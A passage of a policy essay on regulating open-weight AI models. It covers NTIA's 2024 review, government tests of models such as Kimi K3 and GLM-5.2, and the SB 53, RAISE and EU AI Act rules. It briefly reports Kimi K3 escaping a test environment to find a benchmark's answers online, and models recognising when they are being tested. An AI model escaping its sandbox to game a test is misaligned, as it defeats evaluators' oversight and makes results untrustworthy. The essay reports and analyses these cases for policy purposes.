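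Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* makes a similar case and presents it as a way to protect openness, because one serious misuse could turn the public against open models altogether. It recommends safeguards that are harder to remove, preparations to limit the damage from misuse, and clear thresholds for release.

How strict a tiered system is depends on who has to prove what. The final text of SB 1047 prohibited releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Özcan and colleagues would allow a release only when credible evidence shows that people can manage the risks. If tests of a model are inconclusive, its developer might be able to publish it under SB 1047 but not under the Özcan proposal.

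Tests are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those companies could still release their models behind filters, but a tiered system that required proof of safety would probably have barred them from publishing the weights. Testing has also become less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

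### The argument for limits

The arguments for bans and for tiers both depend on the fact that nobody can recall published weights. Harris told TIME that when a published model turns out to be dangerous, "all you can do is just take the damage." If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, waiting lets the developer decide later whether to publish it.

That isn't enough to justify a ban, because it is true of every open model, including the many that have done little harm. Waiting would also deprive scientists of research they could have done in the meantime, and NTIA's *Policy Approaches* warns that restrictions on publishing weights would reduce transparency. So supporters of limits also need to show that a particular model is likely to be dangerous.

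Here they point out that people can easily remove safeguards. Mowshowitz notes that a model's good record as a closed service is weak evidence that it will be safe once people have the weights. He thinks there is better evidence when a clearly stronger model is already public, because the new release then adds little risk. This would favour developers who publish models somewhat behind the best open ones and place most of the burden on those who want to publish the most capable models.

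Advocates of the strictest limits add that a single disaster could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power to guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI comes to outperform people at everything.

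But those researchers were estimating the danger from AI as a whole, not from published weights. A company could build a superintelligence without publishing anything. Mowshowitz wrote in 2024 that he worried mostly about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all of which kept their best models closed. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive disasters people might cause with AI, such as an attack with an engineered virus, and that AI systems that escape human control are the greater danger. The fear of extinction is therefore a better argument for limiting training than for limiting open release.

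Mowshowitz has a more practical reason for acting early. He expects that if dangerous weights spread, governments will try to control every device that can run or fine-tune a model. Rules for a few very large training runs would intrude on hardly anyone by comparison.

### The argument against limiting spread

Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, doubt that governments could keep its capabilities from spreading, because many organisations already know how to build capable models, the cost keeps falling, and criminals would ignore a licensing rule. Allen's question about Europe raises the same difficulty. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya agrees that restricting access would not stop sophisticated actors and says it might favour large AI companies.

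Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that effective limits would concentrate power, because only organisations rich enough to train the most powerful models and people willing to steal them would have them. He fears that such groups could become more powerful than any state.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that limits make society brittle. If a country's safety depends on a few companies keeping a capability to themselves, one theft or leak exposes everybody at once, and nobody has prepared for it. The defences they prefer, such as screening DNA orders and improving cybersecurity, work whether an attacker uses an open model, a stolen model or no AI.

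Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks may always take far fewer resources than defending against them, and suggest biological weapons as an example. Even where defenders can eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers may get capable AI before defenders have secured every important system. They also argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. That is a serious answer to Howard, but it doesn't support closing weights while companies keep training. Doing that would leave even more power with those few people.

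### What the disagreement depends on

MIRI and the "normal technology" side both think that a ban on publishing weights would only delay the spread of a capability. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, a developer with a tenth of the leading company's computing can train an equally capable model about two years later. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should not start imposing such restrictions, while MIRI's researchers conclude that governments must also restrict training and research, or the capability will eventually spread anyway.

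Someone between these positions has to decide how much two years would help. In cybersecurity, they may help a lot if companies use the time to repair their software, and very little if companies put it off. Preparing for an engineered pandemic could take much longer. The answer may therefore differ by danger, which favours narrow restrictions over a general one. NTIA gave the example of models trained on biological data, where limiting access might make it harder to design a weapon. Such a restriction would not affect most open models.

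People also disagree about how long to wait for evidence. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is reasonable if a country could recover from the first dangerous release and then tighten its rules, but much harder to defend if that release could kill millions of people. In 2024, the federal government chose to wait after NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting weights.

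## What did the US government's 2024 review of open weights conclude, and does it still hold?

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) advised the president not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to watch for new dangers and keep the option of restricting some models later. That advice is still reasonable, but some of the facts behind it are out of date. NTIA believed then that no AI model gave a would-be weapon maker more help than the internet did. Since then, several developers have been unable to rule out that their new models would help, and an open model has broken through a simulated company network on its own.

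### Who ordered the review

President Biden ordered the review in his October 2023 executive order on AI. It covered "dual-use foundation models", which are large, general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or evading human control. The order set a minimum size of "tens of billions" of weights, and NTIA excluded models with fewer than 10 billion from its main analysis.

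The agency asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events. It published its findings on 30 July, three days before Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter against SB 1047.

### How the marginal-risk test works

Most commenters agreed with NTIA that the government should assess marginal risk, the risk that publishing a model's weights adds to what already exists. Otherwise, officials might restrict an open model for a danger that a closed model or a search engine poses equally. NTIA compared open models with closed ones, other technology (including smaller AI models), and open models already released.

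Suppose a company wants to publish a model that can explain how to grow a dangerous virus. An official applying the test would first ask whether people could get the same explanation from a closed model. If they could, the danger would come from AI in general, and a rule against publishing weights would not remove it. But the developer of a closed model can block such questions and ban people who keep asking. If the only practical way to get the explanation is to download a model and remove its safeguards, publishing the weights adds to the risk.

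The official would then compare the model with search engines and textbooks. The case for restriction failed on this comparison in 2024, when NTIA wrote that "no current models, proprietary or widely available, offer uplift" (extra help to the user) on weapons tasks compared with information on the internet. It expected that this might change with models trained on confidential or specialised data, or with models that reasoned better over many steps.

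For the official to restrict the new model, it would also have to be substantially more dangerous than the open models already in circulation, which a restriction could not remove.

Even a model that adds risk in all these ways might not lead to a weapon. Someone would still have to obtain the materials, use laboratory equipment and produce the virus, and information may not be the hardest part. The agency was more worried about biological design tools, models that work with DNA or proteins, because these might produce new information instead of repeating what is already public. Many of these tools were too small to meet the executive order's definition.

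In an appendix, NTIA sketched how officials might turn such an assessment into a decision. They would ask how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. In NTIA's example, if someone with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with unregulated materials from a specialist supplier, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. Restricting weights was the only suggested response if an average adult could make the weapon with heavily regulated materials, and it was not suggested at all if only people with specialised doctorates could make it. The agency offered this as an illustration and left the real thresholds to specialists.

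### The three options

NTIA considered restricting open weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting them.

Restrictions could have included a ban on publication, export controls, licences for people who receive weights, or a requirement to release models in stages. They might have kept specialised biological models away from terrorists and advanced models away from rival states. But they would have slowed safety research and might have driven investment abroad. The danger would have remained if other countries kept publishing weights. Some commenters added that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

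At the other extreme, the government could have left developers alone or helped them with subsidies and procurement rules. This would have burdened developers least and might have helped academics recover some of the role in AI research they had lost to companies. The agency rejected this option because the government would have learned less about emerging risks and been less able to respond.

It chose monitoring, although it warned that this would cost the government a good deal and could burden small companies. The work had three stages:

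1. **Collect evidence.** The government would fund research and encourage audits of both open and closed models, or require them where it had the authority. Closed models were especially useful to test because open models tended to match their abilities within months or years.
2. **Evaluate it.** Officials would measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. They would also compare signs of danger with thresholds set beforehand.
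3. **Act on it.** If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, the government could restrict access to some models. It could also leave the weights alone and, for example, control dangerous materials or strengthen the systems that attackers might target.

NTIA thought restricting weights would heavily burden open developers and "should require significant evidence of risk." It suggested the government might use existing export-control law or ask Congress for new powers, but did not examine the legal questions in detail.

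### Two common misreadings

NTIA said there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were justified or that they never would be, so its review did not find that open weights were safe. It also said that people were already using open image generators to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, and that closed providers could prevent this more easily. Most of those generators were too small to fall within the review's scope.

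The review also left open whether later models should be restricted. In a fact sheet published the same day, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". It admitted in the full review that it could offer "relatively little insight" into future releases, because researchers had mostly studied models that were already public.

NTIA recommended that the government wait for evidence, but it acknowledged that proof of danger might arrive only after someone had released a dangerous model, and nobody can recall published weights. It proposed testing the best closed models to anticipate what open models would soon be able to do. That can work only if open models stay behind closed ones and officials act before the open models catch up.

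The agency also recommended that the government decide which open models should be tested before release, and publish the results where possible. The review therefore supports the narrow view that the government had no good reason in 2024 to ban open release, but someone who opposed every duty to test a model before publishing its weights could not fairly cite it.

### Who has done the monitoring?

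NTIA wrote that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. It expected much of the testing to come from the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025, the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish weights. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan also directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI also had to track the adoption of foreign AI and look for security flaws and foreign influence.

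These tasks overlap with what NTIA wanted but serve a different purpose. NTIA asked whether publishing any model's weights, American or foreign, added to the danger. The Action Plan focused on competition between countries. For example, CAISI measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with weapons or cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates".

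CAISI has nonetheless done a good deal of the monitoring. It published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, that December. In 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI. Moonshot launched K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their first results, which covered the model's hacking ability, on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights.

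CAISI can say how far an open model trails the best closed ones, but the US government has not said how good at hacking a model would have to be before it intervened. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that the American and British governments have both recognised restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that neither has a clear procedure for deciding when to use it. Tse and colleagues likewise found in November 2026 that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

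### How well can open models hack?

Open models remain clearly behind the best closed ones at hacking, but they have become much more capable since 2024. CAISI and AISI have measured this with several tests. In CVE-Bench, a model has to attack known software flaws. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking course. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. The model receives a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking through it takes 32 steps, which an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete.

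| Open model and date of test | Test | Open model | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CVE-Bench | 51% | 67% (Anthropic's Opus 4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CTF-Archive | 32% | 71% (OpenAI's GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2, summer 2026 | CTF-Archive | 39% | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2, summer 2026 | ExploitBench | 21% | 57% (Anthropic's Mythos Preview) |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | "The Last Ones" | 17 steps on average | 28.5 steps on average |

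The figures for K2 Thinking come from CAISI. CAISI (2026) estimated DeepSeek's score from a sample of the puzzles, so that score is less certain than the others.

To express such gaps in months, CAISI uses a method from school exams, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that a model is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. CAISI fits both sets of scores to the results, then looks for an earlier American model with about the same ability. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, hacked about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. On this measure, the policymaking runway for hacking was about four months.

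Kimi K3, released a month later, reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The most serious kind of attack in ExploitBench lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 didn't achieve this on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

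The simulated network was easier than many real ones because it had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route to the end. Four closed models had already completed it, the best in seven out of ten attempts, so K3's ability was not new to AI.

Publishing K3's weights still added to the risk under NTIA's test. The institutes measured the American models' abilities with the outer safeguards that the public encounters switched off. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more practical help from K3 than from a stronger closed model, at least until the closed developer's filters fail.

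Irregular, an outside security company, found similar strengths when it ran K3 on its own computers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was particularly good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. K3 did this by adapting publicly known techniques, building its own tools, and working out why earlier attempts had failed.

NTIA's 2024 view of cyberattacks now looks dated. It said the most significant near-term risk from open weights might be more convincing phishing emails, and that hackers might not bother to replace tools that already worked. That was reasonable at the time, when few models could carry out a long attack unaided.

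It is harder to say how much damage open models have done. Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks, including by groups linked to governments, but much of it comes from AI companies studying misuse of their own services. Those companies can't see attackers who run open models privately. However, NTIA pointed out that state-backed hackers had used ChatGPT even though open models were available, so attackers do not always prefer models that nobody can monitor.

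### Can open models help someone make a biological weapon?

The best public evidence on open models and biology comes from OpenAI, which published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at hazardous biology and hacking, to test how dangerous it could become if misused.

Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting experiments. The best models, open and closed, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to what people can do with biology.

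The company released gpt-oss anyway. The open models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 had scored about as well, so gpt-oss probably added little to what people could already download. NTIA had recommended this comparison for anyone considering a restriction. The result is less reassuring about open models as a group, since several now scored close to experts on the same questions.

A high score on written questions doesn't mean a novice could make a weapon, and NTIA's point about materials and laboratory work still applies. But its statement that no model offered uplift is no longer a safe assumption. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out such help. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not rule out Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning that a clear answer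 might soon be "difficult or impossible" to reach with current methods.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators the same month that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If he is right, the proof of safety that some advocates want before a release may never be available.

Government testing has filled little of this gap. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is better evidence of how readily the model helps than of how useful that help would be.

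All of this concerns misuse. Tse and colleagues left loss of human control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk compared with releasing a closed model. Kimi K3 did escape from a test environment in August 2026 to look up a benchmark's answers online, but a closed model might do the same.

### Can developers make open models safer?

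Developers can make an open model harder to misuse, but a determined user can usually remove the safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They think developers can at best make harmful changes expensive and slow. People have already shared thousands of text models fine-tuned to stop refusing requests.

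Refusal tests can therefore mislead. NIST reported that DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did much better in 2026, refusing most malicious hacking requests even when testers used such tricks. Yet it never refused to build attacks in ExploitBench, where the requests did not sound malicious.

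Filtering dangerous material out of the training data tends to last longer, but the results so far are mixed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology. In one, the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. But OpenAI found one version of the method ineffective for gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole field of knowledge, which is difficult for hacking because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

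In October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, so that the open release would not extend what freely available models could do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws. A version trained with the cyberattack material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the release version solved 81 percent, and the original K3 solved 33.3 percent.

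The cuts therefore reduced the improvement over K3 from 57 points to 48, or by about a sixth. Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some performance and for publishing both figures, which let outsiders see what the cuts achieved. But the model it prepared for release still scored more than twice as high on this test as the one that had worried officials in July.

Moonshot also tested DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which scored 85.7 percent. Since a better hacking model was already available, K3.1 Pro arguably added no marginal risk. But if every developer reasons this way, open models can become very dangerous without any single release adding much risk. NTIA saw this problem and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It did not explain how officials should count the combined effect of many small increases in risk.

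### Openness as a help to defenders

Open weights can help defenders as well as attackers. A hospital or power company can use an open model to look for flaws in its software without revealing them to an outside firm. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can use such a model during an attack without depending on a closed provider. Security staff can also practise against the tools that attackers are likely to use. But NTIA noted that many developers do their most effective cyber defence work internally, so defenders do not depend entirely on open weights.

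Whether attackers or defenders gain more is uncertain. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, while a defender has to protect everything and may not trust an unreliable AI model with an important system. Zhang cites an early survey of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. Such an advantage would weaken the defensive case for publishing the most capable hacking models immediately, but not the case for publishing them after defenders have had time to fix their software.

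The benefit for outside scrutiny is easier to show, because CAISI's own work depends on it. Its staff tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on servers they controlled, without having to trust the developers' services or ask permission. DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about two months, but CAISI put the gap at about eight, partly by using non-public tests. Academics benefit too. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

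### Would NTIA's advice be the same now?

The evidence of danger is stronger than in 2024, particularly for hacking, and there is little time left. The government therefore has more reason to set thresholds and prepare to act on them. It might also ask developers to delay publishing a model that did unusually well on hacking tests, so that companies could first fix the flaws the model found.

A general restriction on publishing weights is harder to justify because another of the agency's assumptions has changed. In 2024, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made elsewhere. It worried that rival countries would build on American weights, and hoped that allies would adopt American open models instead of rivals' models. By June 2026, according to CAISI, the most capable open model was probably GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

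The agency warned that restrictions would work only if other countries adopted similar ones. That objection is stronger now that Chinese companies publish the most capable open models. An American ban on publishing weights would stop American companies from releasing competitors to Kimi K3, but K3 would remain available to download.

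## Do the safety laws that passed restrict open models or universities?

None of the three main laws bans publishing weights, and all three leave nearly all university research alone. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require the developers of very large models to publish information about them. The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Its main safety duties begin at a tenth of the American threshold for training compute and apply even to developers who give their weights away. Regulators can also ask a developer to withdraw a model.

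### What California dropped from SB 1047

Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law covers anyone who trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations, according to its text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). SB 1047 had the same threshold but also set a minimum training cost. SB 53 instead separates developers by size, defining a "large" developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

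Any covered developer that publishes weights must post a short report by the day of release. The report must list the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Most developers already put this information in the model card that accompanies a release, and the law accepts a model card.

Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise the results of their assessments.

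SB 53 drops the shutdown duty, the duty to safeguard derivatives, and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. If a large developer's tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could therefore still publish the weights without breaking SB 53, as long as it disclosed the assessment and had not promised to withhold such models.

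A company's promise to follow its own safety framework is the closest thing to a release ban left in the law. If the framework rules out publishing weights above some level of danger, publishing them anyway is a violation. But the company chooses that level, so the law restricts a cautious company more than a reckless one. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

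SB 53 also leaves existing negligence law in place, so a victim's lawyer could quote a company's published assessment against the company. This might make some companies hesitate over a borderline release, but the effect is probably small because a lawyer could usually obtain the same test results during a lawsuit.

Several details help open developers. The framework only has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so publishing weights isn't a security failure. Developers must report a critical safety incident, such as a death caused by loss of control of a model, within 15 days of discovering it, but they don't have to monitor downloaded copies for incidents. Lending a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, which makes it easier for companies to share weights with university laboratories.

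SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. Under SB 1047, information already available from a small open model would not have counted against a developer. SB 53 exempts information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model, whatever the model's size. A large developer therefore can't omit a danger from its assessment on the grounds that an existing open model already poses it. This departs from the marginal-risk test that NTIA recommended, although it matters less in a law that doesn't prohibit release.

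The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly. A smaller developer above the compute threshold still has to publish its report and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-source models or universities. Universities hardly need one at present because their computing power is far below the threshold. However, SB 53 leaves academics without a protection that SB 1047 had offered to unpaid advisers who report dangers at AI companies. The Assembly removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which now cover only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A professor who tests a company's model as an outsider would have to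 rely on other laws for protection.

The threshold could also change. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, after considering the views of academics, the open-source community and others. The department can only recommend changes, but the Legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually need legislation too.

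### New York's exemption for colleges

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced most of its original text with language from California's SB 53. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original test, like SB 1047's, combined 10^26 operations with $100 million in computing costs. According to the National Law Review, the signed version also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Open developers often publish small models made this way. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business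 law* (2026), does not mention distillation and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53.

A developer of open models will have much the same duties in both states, with a few additions in New York. New York will require it to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Penalties there for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A large developer accused of causing harm can still argue under New York's law that someone else was responsible, which could help a company if an outsider altered its published model.

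Large developers will also have to file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services, naming their owners and contacts, before they develop or release a frontier model in New York. The law gives officials no power to refuse a developer that files the statement and pays its share of the office's costs, though the requirement somewhat resembles a licence. A badly drafted sentence sets a fine of $1,000 a day for "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing. A court would probably not apply it to a New York business running downloaded weights whose developer never filed, even though the wording might seem to include one, because only large developers have to file.

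RAISE does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that SB 53 has no such provision.

The exemption addresses one of Li's objections to SB 1047, that a university with enough public money to train a frontier model would fall under the law. But it covers only institutions in New York, so Stanford would not qualify if New Yorkers used its model. A New York university that sold access to such a model might not qualify either, because it might not be doing academic research. Public universities are probably outside the law regardless of the exemption, since RAISE defines a "person" as SB 1047 does.

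### Where Europe's open-source exemption ends

The EU rules set two thresholds for the computation used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". If developers released them today, Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3 would fall between the two thresholds, and Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the higher one. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

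Open-source developers whose models fall between the thresholds are exempt from three duties: writing technical documentation for regulators, writing it for companies that build on the model, and appointing an EU representative if they are based abroad. They must still adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, charge nothing for the model, and let people use, change and redistribute it. A developer does not qualify if the licence allows only research, or if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences have done. Developers can still qualify if they forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, provided the restriction is proportionate.

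The exemption does not apply above 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that these duties apply whether or not the model is open-source.

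The duty to reduce risks lasts for the model's "entire lifecycle", which the Commission takes to include its use after release. This part of the law fits open weights worst, because a developer can't repair copies that other people hold. It can still study the model, warn users and publish a safer version. The guidelines call for effective and proportionate measures and do not treat open release as a breach in itself. But a developer that concluded that only filters and monitoring could keep a serious risk acceptable would struggle to justify publishing the weights, and in that case the EU rules might have much the same result as SB 1047.

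The Act reserves the classification for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so developers of less capable models can ask the Commission to lift it. A company publishing a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B in late 2026 would have a reasonable argument. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

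According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office can demand information, examine a model, and in serious cases ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The office can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Withdrawing an open model would affect only future downloads.

Someone who fine-tunes another developer's model becomes its legal provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The European Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risks. If the fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the Commission instead uses a third of the threshold that the original model had crossed. Unlike SB 1047's fixed number of operations, the European figure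 rises with the size of the original model.

The one-third compute threshold exempts nearly everyone who modifies a large model, and the Commission expects few modifications to reach it for now. The threshold is easier to reach with a small model. If a model took 3 × 10^23 operations to train, a third is 10^23, which the 64-chip laboratory could perform in about 45 days for $139,000. The laboratory would then have to document its own changes and data, but not the whole model.

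### Does Europe's research exemption cover publishing a model?

By the same arithmetic, a university training a new model could pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 operations in six and a half weeks on 64 chips. That is the only threshold in the three laws that an ordinary laboratory might cross. The Act's research exemptions determine whether the university would then have any duties.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act does not apply to models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research", as reproduced by AGORA. *Recital 25*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the Act should not otherwise affect research on a model before anyone places it on the market. A laboratory can therefore train and study a model privately without any duties under the Act.

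*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) argues that publishing a model may end this protection. Researchers routinely upload models with their papers, and leading conferences encourage them to. The Act can treat a free download as placing a model on the market, and its research exemption mentions putting a model into service but not publishing it. Wernick and Meding, who work on AI law at the University of Tübingen, warn that researchers could face duties written for companies like Google and Meta, and that this might discourage them from publishing.

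There are good arguments on the other side, and Wernick and Meding set out several of them. A model reaches the market only if someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Under EU guidance on product law, occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not normally count. Another recital says that the duties for general-purpose models do not extend to people who develop them for scientific research. Recitals are not binding, but they help courts interpret unclear rules. Wernick and Meding reply that "commercial activity" is broad enough to include non-profit bodies, and that the Act expressly allows a public authority to be a provider.

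The Commission's guidelines, published the month after their paper, give academics some further reassurance. The Commission had proposed a different lower threshold, citing models trained with less than 10^23 operations. It changed the figure because academic groups and research non-profits had made those models purely for research, and it considered them unrepresentative of what the law should cover. A university that publishes a general-purpose model with a paper is therefore unlikely to be a target, though one developing a model with a company has more reason to worry.

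Wernick and Meding advise researchers to protect themselves by stating that a model is for research only. They admit that this doesn't work well for general-purpose models, and the guidelines have since made it riskier, because a model with a research-only licence doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption. A university releasing such a model would be safer using an ordinary open-source licence. Even if the Act applied, the university would then need only the copyright policy and the data summary, unless the model posed systemic risk.

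Wernick and Meding's warning is more serious for other parts of the Act. A public demonstration of a program that marks exams or screens job applicants might count as a "high-risk" system, which the open-source exemption does not cover. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for such systems to 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Wernick and Meding had asked for a revision of the Act, or an authoritative interpretation, that confirmed researchers' freedom to publish. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists the Omnibus's main changes, and none of them concerns the research or open-source exemptions.

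### One release under four sets of rules

Suppose a company with $200 million in annual revenue and no affiliates trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights under an open-source licence. At $2 per chip-hour, the training costs about $278 million, so the company must be spending investors' money. A university then fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations, which takes four and a half days on 64 chips and costs about $14,000.

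| Rules | What the company owes | Maximum penalty for the company | What the university owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A safety plan, tests before release, reasonable care, yearly audits and compliance statements. No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm. | About $28 million for a first violation, plus uncapped damages | Nothing |
| SB 53 | A basic report at release, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections, and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No civil penalty for the reporting duties, because its revenue is below $500 million | Nothing |
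| RAISE, from January 2027 | A basic report at release, incident reports within 72 hours, and no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No civil penalty for the reporting duties, for the same reason | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Notification, testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity, documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary | €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover is only about $6 million | Nothing |

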